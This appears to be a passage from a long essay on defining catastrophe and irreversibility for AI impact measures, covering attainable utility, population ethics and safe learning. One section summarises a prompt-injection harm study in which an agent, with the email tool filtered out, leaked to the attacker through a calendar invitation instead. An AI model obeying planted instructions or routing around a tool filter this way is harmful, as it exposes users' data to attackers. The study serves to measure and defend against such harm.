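The two views also differ on how much the last survivors matter. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit said that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He saw a much greater difference between the two wars, because only the second ends human history. If we count only living agents who lose their options, we have to agree with most people, because the first 99 percent of deaths matter 99 times as much as the last 1 percent. To reach Parfit's answer, we also have to count agents who don't exist yet, and Bostrom estimates that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth.

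Bostrom and Turner agree that a catastrophe is not bad by definition. Bostrom counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even one that some theory of value would judge relatively benign, though he thinks most would be bad. Turner accepts that a catastrophe can be the better of two outcomes.

### What is potential?

Greaves objects to interpreting potential as the value of the best future still possible, because hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. She also describes a global dictatorship that has about a 1 percent chance of falling and will otherwise last until humanity dies out. The best possible future has barely changed, but this is clearly the kind of disaster that the definition should include.

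This suggestion differs from attainable utility, which also looks for the best an agent could do but takes account of probabilities. Suppose an agent with goal A falls into the dead end D, and there is a 1 percent chance that a way back to the hub opens at once and otherwise none ever does. The best possible future is worth 8.1, not much less than the 9 the agent could attain at the hub. The agent's attainable utility is 1 percent of 8.1, or 0.081.

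A closer match is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this too, since many of the worst scenarios are bad precisely because humanity won't follow that course. Humanity under a permanent dictatorship could be free tomorrow if everyone, including the dictator, behaved well, so the dictatorship would not count as a catastrophe by this measure.

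Turner's definition largely avoids this objection because he considers each agent separately. For each subject, the dictator's behaviour is part of the environment, and even the subject's best plan achieves little. But the objection still applies when the failure is the agent's own, such as when everyone loses the will to do anything, because the standard measure of POWER assumes that agents follow the best plan.

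Greaves concludes that potential should mean expected value, without the assumption of good behaviour. On that reading, defining a catastrophe by lost potential is equivalent to defining it by lost value.

### Measuring lost value

Greaves would call an event an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She measures that value as the difference in value between our present prospects and immediate, painless extinction. The fraction is necessarily vague, and she considers both 90 and 50 percent reasonable.

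Greaves uses expected value because any action might turn out to have terrible results. Helping someone across a road could change which people are born later and thereby lead to a dictatorship a century from now, but it would be odd to call the help a catastrophe. She also wants to separate causing a disaster from revealing it. In one example, people living under a dictatorship expect to overthrow it, but its leaders secretly have AI technology that makes it permanent. When people find out, the value they expect from the future collapses. Greaves would prefer to say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover, so she counts only the change that an event causes.

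The same distinction matters for attainable utility, because Turner explains the feeling of impact by changes in what we believe. In a comment on Turner's post, John Wentworth imagined a person who believes in ghosts and wants them to be happy. We could protect what this person believes they can attain by deceiving them, but it is unclear what it would mean to protect what they can really attain, since there are no ghosts. Turner agreed that this was a problem, and added that an AI system protecting people's beliefs might distract someone who was about to realise that they were driving off a cliff. A catastrophe has to be judged by the real loss, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

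Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, offer a different scale for the value lost when an AI agent pursues the wrong goal. They find it unhelpful to compare the agent's result with the best possible one, because an agent can fall short of that and still do a lot of good. Comparing it with the worst possible result is too lenient, because only a malicious agent would aim for that. Someone who cuts down a rainforest harms the animals in it, but arguably far less than someone who sets out to torture them.

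They therefore choose two other reference points. The *baseline value*, V∅, is the value that the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. A result below this is harmful, but it may be trivial, as when a robot knocks over a vase. The *orthogonal value*, V⊥, is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. Roughly, it shows how things would be without the benefits of human effort. A result V is η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

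V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

At η = 0, this includes every result at or below the baseline, while at η = 1 the agent must have undone all the benefits. Greaves's test has the same form, with extinction in place of the orthogonal value.

These values are averages over the preferences the designer might have. Marklund and colleagues assume that the designer could in principle write down their preferences as a computer program, given enough time, but doesn't yet know which program it would be. POWER also averages over goals, but it uses the best result available for each goal, whereas Marklund and colleagues use the result that actually follows.

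Their worked example is a 48-by-48 grid of places whose edges wrap around. The reward is about 1 near the best place, about −1 near the worst, and close to 0 far from both. The best and worst places are random, so the average reward of any fixed place is exactly 0. The orthogonal value, which is the expected value of a course of events chosen without regard to those two places, is therefore also 0.

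Human activity has already brought the world fairly close to the best place. If nobody deploys the agent, the world has an 80 percent chance of moving one step closer at each time step, and otherwise stays put. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at the starting point would be worth about 4.1, and the expected improvement adds about 3.7. The baseline value is therefore about 7.8, and a result of 3.9 or less is half-catastrophic.

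An agent can therefore do badly without damaging anything that already exists. If it stopped human progress by freezing the world at the starting point, the result would be 4.1. This is 47 percent of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal value, which makes it almost half-catastrophic.

### The Minecraft argument

Marklund and colleagues admit that nothing in the grid would seem like a catastrophe to anyone. They use Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks, to show that the drop to the orthogonal value can be catastrophic. In their example, a person has spent a long time building a city, and an AI agent is supposed to help finish it. The game world is 1,000 blocks long, wide and high, and there are 440 kinds of block, so the world has 440 to the power of a billion possible states.

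An unrelated course of events could still preserve the city by luck, or by picking out that one arrangement. To rule this out, they define the orthogonal value using the simplest distribution over courses of events, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. In Python, a program they count as 12 symbols gives every state the same probability. A typical state drawn this way is a jumble of blocks with no proper buildings. Another short program puts all the probability on a world full of air.

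They then argue that no program this short could describe a desirable city, because parks and sophisticated buildings take more than 12 symbols to specify. For the same reason, no such program could describe a city the designer would hate, such as one where every building looks like a giant spider. So the simplest distribution gives a result far below the baseline but far above the worst case. They argue this informally, without checking every short program, and claim only that an exception is very unlikely.

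The argument also depends on the programming language. If someone invented a language in which the ideal city had the shortest description, the orthogonal value could be excellent. Marklund and colleagues call such languages pathological and expect the result to be the same in every commonly used language as in Python. But they leave open why simple states in the common languages are so rarely desirable.

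This makes no difference in the grid, where every fixed place has the same average reward, but it does in the four-place world. Suppose a designer has one of the four goals with equal probability and already lives in the place that the goal rewards. The baseline value is 10. The orthogonal value is 2 if the simplest distribution gives all five places equal probability at each step, 0 if it puts all the probability on the hub, and 2.5 if it puts all the probability on one outer place. An agent that moves the designer to D for good achieves 2.5 on average, since one designer in four wants to be there. That is 94, 75 or 100 percent of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal value, depending on the language. Each case is a disaster, but the percentage is less precise than the formula implies.

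Marklund and colleagues also considered other reference points. Researchers often compare an agent with one that acts at random. Random actions would leave the city in Minecraft almost untouched but could wreck everything in some other environments, so this comparison doesn't have a stable meaning. In an early draft, they used the result of a highly competent agent pursuing an unrelated goal. They dropped this because it would be a suitable standard of catastrophe only if such agents do cause catastrophes, which depends on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. The definition would have assumed something close to Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture.

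### The same cases under each definition

Marklund and colleagues' test is for deployed agents, but we can apply it to any event by comparing the world with and without that event. In the encryption key example, suppose a country's hospitals and banks encrypt their records and someone loses the only key. The trauma is the one Turner describes.

| Event | Physical harm | Lost potential | Lost value | Lost options |
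|---|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone on Earth | Enormous | Total | Nearly total | Nearly total, for almost any goal |
| Someone loses the encryption key | A few bits of data | None, if the country recovers | As much as people would have gained from the records | Large for everyone who relied on the records |
| Humans are tortured on a distant planet | Severe for the victims, tiny as a change to the universe | None, if the rest of humanity is unaffected | Large for anyone who cares | Large for the victims, none for others |
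| A trauma disables all humans | Slight | Drastic, if permanent | Large | Large for humans, none for trout or AI systems |
| Someone jumbles stars that nobody can reach | Enormous, but with no victims | None | None, unless someone cares about the pattern | None |

Physical harm is the least reliable measure of a catastrophe. By that measure, the stars rank with the asteroid and the key hardly counts. Lost potential gives sensible results, but it covers only disasters that damage the whole future, and most don't.

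People can lose an option without losing value if they would never have used it. If nobody was ever going to open the hospital records again, losing the key removes an option but no value. Similarly, suppose a robot in the four-place world seals the exit from A while a person with goal A is there. The person was going to stay anyway, so their result is still 10 and no value is lost. But POWER falls from 0.925 to 0.25, and if the person's goal changes to B, they can attain nothing instead of 8.1. A designer who might be wrong about what people want therefore has a good reason to track people's options as well as the expected result.

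### Suffering that leaves abilities intact

The option view has its own blind spot, which is suffering that doesn't stop anyone from doing anything. Suppose endless torture begins somewhere in the four-place world, beyond the agent's reach. An agent at the hub can still go wherever it could before, so its attainable utility for the four goals, its POWER and its empowerment stay the same.

We can make the torture count by including goals that penalise it. If a version of goal A also subtracts 1 for every step of torture, its attainable utility at the hub falls from 9 to −1. When a quarter of the goals have this penalty, POWER falls from 1 to 0.75, the same drop as when a rockfall closes A. But if another quarter of the goals reward the torture by the same amount, POWER goes back up to 1. The effects also balance under a distribution that gives every state an independent random reward, because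 a random goal is as likely to favour states with torture as states without it. To register suffering as a loss, we have to give more weight to goals that oppose it, and then we are no longer measuring something that matters whatever one's goals are.

Someone in severe pain can still be able to work, travel and make plans, although Turner could correctly reply that torture nearly always destroys its victims' abilities. Greaves describes a more extreme case, in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century who live in unrelieved torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. Nobody who existed beforehand loses any options, and the victims never had any to lose. Yet if there are enough victims, the loss of expected value is as great as from human extinction. Greaves thinks we might still want to exclude this case from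 existential catastrophes, because realistic existential catastrophes make the whole future worse, but she doesn't doubt that it would be terrible.

The option view also makes it hard to judge how bad a catastrophe is. The commenter on *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* who said that an asteroid prevents torture also worried that the word "catastrophe" hides the difference between a dead world and one that is as bad as possible. Counting ruined goals gives the same result for both, although their values clearly differ. In Marklund and colleagues' grid, a course of events unrelated to the designer's wishes is worth 0 and staying at the worst place forever is worth about −10, but both are fully catastrophic by their test because η is capped at 1.

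Turner classifies the torture on the distant planet as value impact, so he does not deny that suffering matters. This is consistent, but it means his claim that most human catastrophes are objective catastrophes has a serious exception. A definition by lost value can include such suffering, but only if the person whose values it uses cares about the victims. If a designer cares nothing for the people on the distant planet, their torture leaves V at the baseline.

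## When a loss is irreversible

In the calculations so far, an agent that enters D stays there forever, but many real losses are temporary. A burnt forest can grow back over a century, and a company that deletes its files by mistake may have a backup. Turner's definition uses the word "destroys" but leaves open whether an agent could get its ability back.

### Meanings of the word

In the broadest sense, an event is irreversible if the world can never return to exactly its earlier state. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes in *Irreversibility* (2010) that any loss is irreversible in this sense because time keeps passing. For example, a cup of tea is gone for good after you drink it, even though you can make another. Nearly every event is irreversible by this definition, so it doesn't help us pick out catastrophes.

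Here we use a narrower sense, in which an event is irreversible if it removes an option that the agent can never regain. An *irreversible loss* is a loss of attainable utility that no available course of action can make up for, however long the agent waits. An agent with goal A suffers such a loss when it enters D.

People also call a loss irreversible when they could regain an option only with great effort or expense, or after a long delay. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so climate change may be effectively irreversible. Turner's credit card under the fridge is a trivial example.

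Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier situation, or if whatever people can do is not enough. He adds that outsiders may never know whether it is enough. In terms of attainable utility, a remedy is enough if the agent can do as well by its goal as it could have done without the loss. The same remedy may then be enough for one goal but not for another. If a fire destroys a painting, a perfect copy is enough for someone who wants to look at it, but not for someone who wants the canvas the artist touched. Sunstein's 2010 article describes one approach that defines irreversible losses as losses of distinctive or even unique things. By Turner's standard, uniqueness matters only to agents who care about that particular thing, so the loss of something unique is often value-specific.

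### Recovery after a delay

Attainable utility already includes any recovery the agent could make, because some policies begin with repairs. It also includes repairs that other people will make, because their behaviour is part of the agent's environment. If an agent can recover quickly and easily, its attainable utility hardly falls, so Turner doesn't need the word "irreversible" in his definition.

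Suppose that D has a slow exit, so that an agent that wants to leave is back at the hub ten steps later. At γ = 0.9, the attainable utility for goal A is 9 at the hub. An agent in D has to wait ten steps for the same opportunity, so its attainable utility is 0.9¹⁰ × 9 = 3.14, a loss of about 65 percent. A more patient agent loses much less:

| Discount factor | Goal A at the hub | Goal A in D, with the slow exit | Share lost | POWER in D, with the slow exit |
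|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 3.14 | 65% | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 89.5 | 10% | 0.93 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 989 | 1% | 0.99 |

Without an exit, the share lost is 100 percent at every discount factor, and POWER in D is always 0.25.

This suggests testing whether a loss is reversible by calculating what share of its attainable utility an agent loses as γ approaches 1. If that share shrinks to zero, the loss is reversible; otherwise, the part that remains is irreversible. Turner doesn't propose this test, which is only an illustration here.

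The test also applies to partial losses. If a landslide permanently halves the reward in A, an agent at the hub loses 50 percent at every discount factor. If the exit from D has a 1 percent chance of opening at each step, the share lost is about 92 percent at γ = 0.9, 50 percent at γ = 0.99 and 9 percent at γ = 0.999. The share keeps falling as γ approaches 1 because the exit is certain to open eventually. But if the exit has a single 1 percent chance of opening at the start and otherwise stays shut, the share lost approaches 99 percent.

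One-off penalties, like delays, matter less to a more patient agent, meaning one with γ closer to 1. Suppose an agent can leave D in one step but loses 50 units of reward by doing so. At γ = 0.9, all the reward it could earn afterwards is worth less than 50, so it stays in D and goal A is ruined. At γ = 0.99, leaving is worthwhile and the agent loses about half of its attainable utility. At γ = 0.999, it loses about 5 percent.

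Sunstein's remark about time also applies to these figures. With the ten-step exit, the loss for goal A is 5.9 at γ = 0.9, 9.5 at γ = 0.99 and 9.95 at γ = 0.999. As γ approaches 1, the loss approaches 10, the reward from ten steps in A that the agent can never get back. The loss shrinks as a share of the total only because the future as a whole becomes much more valuable.

The test therefore classifies losses as reversible or irreversible but doesn't measure how bad they are. It would classify a disaster as reversible even if recovery took a million years. It also suits long-lasting agents better than people, who can't wait indefinitely. An event can be a catastrophe for an agent without being irreversible. At γ = 0.9, an agent with goal A still loses more than half of its attainable utility because of the slow exit, and that was the threshold used earlier for ruining a goal.

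### The value of waiting

When we expect to learn more, we should be less willing to risk an irreversible loss than a reversible one that is equally large on average. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. They considered land that someone could develop irreversibly before anyone knows how much people will value it in its natural state. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict such development to some extent.

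Suppose that developing a site now is worth 14. Preserving it has a 0.4 probability of turning out to be worth 30 and is otherwise worth nothing. Preserving it for good is worth 0.4 × 30 = 12 on average, so developing it now looks better. But the owner can also wait until the value of preservation is known, then preserve the site if that value is 30 or develop it if the value is 0. Developing it late is worth 13, so waiting is worth 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 13 = 19.8 on average.

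The calculation uses only averages, so it doesn't assume that the owner dislikes risk. Waiting is valuable because the owner can act on new information. Without that information, waiting would be worth at most 13, and developing now would be better. Arrow and Fisher called this extra benefit of staying flexible *quasi-option value*.

We can check that irreversibility is what makes waiting better by removing it. Suppose that 1 of the development's value of 14 comes during the waiting period and the other 13 afterwards, and that the owner can undo the development for free. Developing now is then worth 0.4 × 31 + 0.6 × 14 = 20.8, slightly more than waiting. If undoing it costs more than 2.5, waiting is better again. If it costs more than 17, the owner would never undo the development, even after learning that preservation was worth 30. The development is then irreversible in practice, even though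 the site could still be physically restored.

The same reasoning applies to a robot whose designers are unsure what they want. Suppose the robot is at the hub, the right goal is either A or D, and the designers will find out which in one step. D has no exit, and γ is 0.9. If the robot waits at the hub until they know, it gets 8.1 in either case. If it goes to A straight away, it gets 9 if A is right and 7.29 if D is right, because it has to go back through the hub. If it goes to D straight away, it gets 9 if D is right and 0 if A is right. So it should go straight to A if the designers think A is more than about 47 percent likely to be right, but straight to D only if they think D is more than 90 percent likely.

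### When caution is also irreversible

Sunstein recommends this kind of caution to regulators in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When regulators face an irreversible harm and don't know its size or likelihood, he thinks they should pay for an option to prevent it later. In the example of the site, the owner doesn't need a precise probability, because waiting is better than developing now as long as the chance that preservation is valuable exceeds 1 in 17, or about 6 percent. Sunstein thinks American environmental statutes that emphasise irreversibility, such as the National Environmental Policy Act, implicitly reflect this idea. For possible catastrophes he recommends special precautions against the worst case, partly because people fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss matters.

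He also warns that sometimes every option can cause irreversible harm. A regulator who delays a medicine for further study can still ban it later, but patients who die in the meantime can't benefit from a later approval. Similarly, suppose the only builder interested in the site will leave if the owner waits, and nobody else will ever develop it. Late development then pays 0 instead of 13. Waiting is worth only 12, so the owner should develop now.

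This makes "avoid irreversible actions" a poor rule when doing nothing also closes off options. We have to compare the options each choice would remove, how likely we are to want them, and how much we would learn by waiting. This doesn't refute Arrow and Fisher, whose argument depends on one choice being easier to undo than the other.

### Smallpox, frozen cells and expensive repairs

The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Most people hope this is irreversible, which shows that permanence isn't bad in itself. By the definition above, eradication was an irreversible loss only for any agents who wanted smallpox to spread. It raised attainable utility for almost everyone else, because death and disability make nearly any goal harder to achieve.

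The virus still exists in two official laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, and the organisation's member states have repeatedly postponed a decision to destroy it. Destroying the stocks would remove an option researchers might want if the disease returned, while keeping them risks a leak that could kill people. As in Sunstein's warning, both choices risk irreversible loss.

Extinction is the standard example of an irreversible event, but stored DNA might make some extinctions reversible. In 2003, scientists used frozen cells to clone a Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat that had died out three years earlier, but the kid died within minutes. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that such methods will ever return a species to the wild. For someone whose goal is to have these animals in the wild, the share of attainable utility lost approaches 70 percent as the discount factor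 γ approaches 1. Destroying the frozen cells would then remove the other 30 percent. For someone who cares about the unbroken line of descent, the loss was already total when the last animal died.

Other damage can be reversed only by a richer society. Suppose cleaning up a poisoned lake costs ten times what a country can afford, and the amount it can afford grows by 2 percent a year. The country will be able to pay after about 116 years. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, an agent that wants to use the lake loses 69 percent of its attainable utility, and with 0.999 it loses 11 percent. The country can reverse the loss if it lasts that long, but not within the lifetime of anyone who lives by the lake today.

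This also assumes that the damage doesn't stop the country from growing richer. If its farms and factories depended on water from the lake, the country might never be able to afford the repair. A disaster can become irreversible by destroying the means of recovery, even if each piece of damage could in principle be repaired. Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation includes such disasters.

### Learning when some mistakes are final

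An agent that doesn't know its environment may discover that an action is irreversible only by taking it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms with proven guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour. This is fine if the agent can always make up for its errors, but a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

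A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty of irreversible losses. An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. The agent can't safely try either action or rule either out, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result without further assumptions.

Researchers have usually avoided the problem by making assumptions that exclude it. Some periodically reset the agent or assume it can reach any state from any other. Others judge the agent only by how well it does from the state it has reached. By that standard, an agent with goal A that has entered D performs perfectly, because every policy available to it there is worth 0. A smaller group tells the agent beforehand which actions are dangerous or gives it a policy known to be safe.

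Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent ask a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises a surgical robot. The mentor then shows what they would do in the agent's situation. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) explains that asking for help is not enough, because the agent also needs a way to decide when to ask.

The solution assumes *local generalisation*, meaning that if the mentor's action works well in one situation, it works almost as well in a similar one. For instance, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably indicate similar risks of cancer if they are otherwise similar. At each step, a default algorithm suggests an action. The agent takes that action if it has seen the mentor choose it in a similar enough situation. Otherwise it asks the mentor and does what the mentor does.

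The agent has to be very reliable because a catastrophe can happen at any step. If it has a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding one at each step, it has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero as the planned number of steps grows. They prove that their algorithm achieves this while asking for help at an ever lower rate. They also prove that its average reward approaches the mentor's, even though the agent can never start over and the number of possible situations may be infinite.

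The agent may need to ask for help often for the guarantee to hold. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on requests grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) for T steps. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 3 percent of a million steps when n is 1, but about 53 percent when n is 10. The agent also has to recognise unfamiliar situations, which Plaut and colleagues concede is far from trivial. It learns to do only about as well as its mentor, so if the mentor would walk into D, the guarantee does not rule out the agent doing the same.

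### Grading the actions of software agents

Developers of AI agents that can send emails, delete files and make payments need to decide which of these actions count as irreversible. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), which grades the harm an agent does when an attacker has hidden instructions in its documents, counts an action as reversible if the environment offers an operation that restores the earlier state. Writing a draft is reversible because the user can discard it. Deleting a file is irreversible if the storage system keeps no earlier versions.

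The scale runs from 0 to 6. Levels 0 and 1 are for episodes with no harmful effect and for attempts that a safeguard blocked. A harmful action that affects only the user is level 2 if it is reversible and level 3 if it isn't. An action that reaches someone else is level 4, one that gives someone new access or powers is level 5, and a chain of increasingly harmful actions is level 6.

Owiredu-Ashley tested this on simulated office tasks. When a filter removed dangerous tools from those available to one model, the attack success rate fell from 40 percent to zero by the standard measure. But that measure only checked for an email, so it missed an episode in which the agent, lacking the email tool, invited the attacker's address to a calendar event instead. That episode counts as level 4.

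Once an action affects someone else, its level on the scale no longer depends on whether it can be reversed. Sending a calendar invitation is at level 4 even if the user withdraws it a minute later, which puts it above permanently deleting the user's only copy of a file. The level also depends on the tool and not on the user's wider situation. Deleting a file from a drive with no restore function is at level 3 even if the user has a copy at home and has lost nothing.

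In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) classify tools by their consequences instead of their mechanisms. They label a tool "write" if its changes can be corrected later and "destructive" if they can't be taken back, which includes removing data, reaching other people and moving money. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but they label it destructive because the recipients have read it. An agent must propose any destructive action and wait for the user to confirm it. This keeps the user's options open with little delay, since they can still approve the action a moment later.

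The small language models they trained learned to ask for confirmation when using familiar tools. But a model that never saw the labels tied the habit to the tools' names and lost much of it with new tools. The labels are also too crude to separate reversible actions from irreversible ones. They count placing an order as destructive because it moves money, although a customer can often return the goods for a refund.

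Computer users may also care more about reaching an acceptable state than about restoring the exact earlier one. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that installs a malicious update, which makes the computer take part in attacks on other machines. The agent could disconnect the computer from the network, roll back the update, restore a backup, or wipe the disk and change every password. These remedies differ in speed, thoroughness and side effects, and none can recall the traffic the computer has already sent.

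Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons of recovery plans and found that people generally preferred quick, narrowly targeted plans to more thorough ones. But when two people rated the same pair of plans, they agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). We'd expect this if recovery depends on the goal. A quick fix may restore everything one user wants to do but leave another unable to trust the machine.

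The definition closest to the one used here is in Chen (2026), *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*. Chen wants to insure each action of an AI agent separately, and compares it with a safer alternative fixed in advance, such as drafting a payment for approval instead of making it. An action creates an irreversible exposure only if it could lead to a loss at least δ larger than the alternative's, and no permitted course of action afterwards could reduce that difference by more than a smaller amount η. If an agent wrongly pays out $10,000 and can recover at most $3,000, then $7,000 of the loss is irreversible. Chen proves that if the insurer's measure of risk registers such losses, permission to take the action must have a positive price.

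Like attainable utility, this definition considers the best available recovery. But Chen's model ends at a fixed time, so a refund that arrives later doesn't count. The same payment could be irreversible under a one-month policy and reversible under a one-year policy.

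## Losses where no agent is present

Turner explains in a footnote to *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* that the agents who lose their abilities don't have to be present in the world. Breaking a fish tank, he says, destroys a fish's ability to live there, even if there is no fish in the tank.

It is easy to take this to mean that breaking an empty tank is bad. Turner claims only that an ability has gone, and someone could agree with him and still not care. If a tank breaks on its way to the rubbish dump, a fish could have lived in it before and can't now, but nobody has a reason to mind. To show that such a loss can matter, we need a longer argument:

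1. What an agent can do from a place depends on the place and the kind of agent, not on whether anyone is there.
2. An event that irreversibly removes such an ability removes it for everyone who arrives later.
3. The abilities of later arrivals matter.
4. So the event can matter now, even though nobody is present.

Turner asserts only the first of these in his footnote. The conclusion needs all three premises, and philosophers have disputed the third for decades.

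### Whose ability is it?

Turner's mathematics fits the idea that an ability can exist with no one there to use it. Attainable utility is defined for every state an agent could be in, including states that no agent ever enters. If a rockfall closes A in the four-place world while the hub is empty, POWER at the hub falls by the same amount as it would if someone were there.

A mountain hut that sleeps six has room for six even on nights when nobody is in it, and it loses that capacity if it burns down. Similarly, the empty tank was suitable for fish, in the sense that a fish would have survived in it. One could object that this suitability was never an ability, because an ability has to belong to somebody. That may be right about the word "ability", but the tank can still lose its suitability while it is empty.

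The objection does show that we have to specify the kind of agent. A tank of cold fresh water will keep a trout alive but kill a clownfish, so breaking the tank is no loss to clownfish. When agents are present, we can find out what they are and what they want. When a place is empty, we have to decide which possible visitors to consider. We also can't weight each goal by the share of agents who have it, because there are no agents to count. We have to either base the weights on a forecast of who will arrive or weight all goals equally.

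Counting the agents who have lost something is harder, and Turner's definition requires many of them. If every fish we can imagine counts, then breaking any small tank takes something from an unlimited number of fish and is an enormous catastrophe. We could count only as many fish as the tank holds at once, but that could be too few, because hundreds might live in it one after another. A sensible count has to include only fish that will live in the tank or have some real chance of doing so. The footnote is therefore more useful for explaining what a loss of ability is than for counting victims.

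### The loss has to outlast the vacancy

A temporary loss immediately harms an agent that is present, but an absent agent may avoid it entirely. Suppose a rockfall closes A for ten steps and γ is 0.9. An agent with goal A that is at the hub when the rocks fall can attain only 3.14, as with the slow exit from D. If it arrives four steps after the rockfall, it waits only six steps and can attain 4.78. If it arrives after ten steps, it can attain the full 9.

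If a closure is permanent, the agent loses 9 no matter when the agent arrives. But if a place will be empty for a century, damage that heals within that century harms no later visitors.

Later arrivals may also be able to undo damage that seemed permanent. A fish can't mend its tank, but its owner can buy another, and visitors with good machinery might quickly clear the rocks that no earlier visitor could move. Whether damage is reversible can therefore depend on the abilities of whoever arrives.

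### Do later arrivals count?

Some philosophers hold *person-affecting* views, on which an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Jan Narveson gave an early defence of this view in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). He was answering the objection that utilitarians, who want to promote happiness, must think we have a duty to produce as many happy children as possible. He argued that a duty always arises on somebody's account, and that if we can't identify effects on certain people, we have "no moral material to work on" and may do as we like.

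Narveson imagines a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to increase. A city of extremely happy Martians is going to join the country. Average happiness will rise, but no existing Fervian will be any happier, and Narveson thinks the Fervians would be right to feel cheated. He sees the same fallacy in the claim that having a happy child increases the general happiness. Broome (2005) quotes Narveson's best-known summary of his position: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome shares this view and calls it the intuition of neutrality.

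In *Population and Having Children Now*, Narveson restricts our duties to actual people, as opposed to possible ones, but allows that some actual people may be in the future. He therefore objects to counting people who will never exist, not people who don't exist yet. Suppose someone burns down an abandoned mountain hut, and a climber who was relying on it freezes there the following winter. The climber was already a real person when the hut burned, so Narveson has no reason to ignore the death. The same should hold if the fire happened before the climber was born.

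Narveson and other philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss when an event prevents people from existing. Suppose a distant planet could support a colony, but something makes it barren before anyone sets out. The colonists stay at home, and the descendants they would have had on the planet never exist. Narveson thinks nobody loses anything by not being born. Pummer, in *Adding Happy People*, thinks nobody has adequately defended the view that adding miserable people is bad but adding happy people isn't good. He believes we have a lot of reason to colonise planets throughout the galaxy to bring about trillions of happy lives. If he is right, the loss of the planet could be enormous.

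Turner's definition does not settle this dispute. The people who wanted to go have lost an option, so their attainable utility falls. The definition assigns no loss to the descendants, because it compares what an agent can do in two situations, and someone who never exists isn't in either.

### Different people, fewer options

Derek Parfit raised a further difficulty, the *non-identity problem*. A large decision affects where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few generations the people alive are different from those who would have been alive if the decision had gone the other way.

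Suppose a community at the hub closes A permanently in return for some immediate benefit. Two centuries later, a woman at the hub has goal A and can attain nothing. She might want to complain that she could have attained 9, but she would never have existed if the community had kept A open. As long as her life is worth living, it's hard to say that the closure made her worse off. Narveson accepts this kind of reasoning because he thinks harm and benefit involve comparing a person with that same person in another condition, and she would not exist in the alternative.

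The natural reply is to compare situations instead of people. Attainable utility depends on the state and the goal, not on who has the goal. Anyone at the hub with goal A can attain 9 if A is open and 0 if it is closed. The later generation therefore inherits fewer options, whoever they turn out to be.

This shows that ability is lost, but someone with a strict person-affecting view can accept the arithmetic and still deny that anything bad has happened. To answer them, we need a moral principle such as the one Parfit proposed: if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This seems very plausible, because without it we would have no objection on our descendants' behalf to using up everything they might need, as long as doing so changed which people were born. Turner's definition does not imply this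 principle, so it has to be added.

The problem also doesn't affect every case. A fire in an abandoned hut has little effect on which children people have in the valley below. If the same climbers will come whether or not the hut burns, they have an ordinary complaint about its loss.

### The last man

The argument from later arrivals gives us no reason to care about a loss if nobody will ever come. The Australian philosopher Richard Routley thought that we should sometimes care anyway. In 1973 he described the last man alive after the collapse of the world system, who kills every animal and plant he can, perhaps painlessly.

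In *The Last Man*, Lamb (2018) reconstructs Routley's argument against a principle that Routley thought lay at the core of Western ethics. The principle allows people to do what they wish as long as they don't harm others and aren't likely to harm themselves irreparably. The last man satisfies both conditions if "others" means only other people, or if it includes animals but only suffering counts as harm to them. But Routley thought that the man's actions are plainly wrong, and that the principle must therefore be false.

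According to Lamb, if the example works, it shows that we need an ethic that judges actions on environmental grounds, but not that trees have rights. It also doesn't commit anyone to the view that living things have intrinsic value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* explains as the value of things as ends in themselves, whether or not they are useful for anything else. Still, the wrong can't be that people lose something useful, because there will be no more people. As Lamb notes, we can even imagine that the destruction happens after the man's own death.

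The example is a flawed test of Turner's idea because the animals are present. Trout are among the agents in Turner's illustration, and a man who kills every trout destroys their ability to do anything. Much of the destruction is therefore an ordinary loss to agents who are present.

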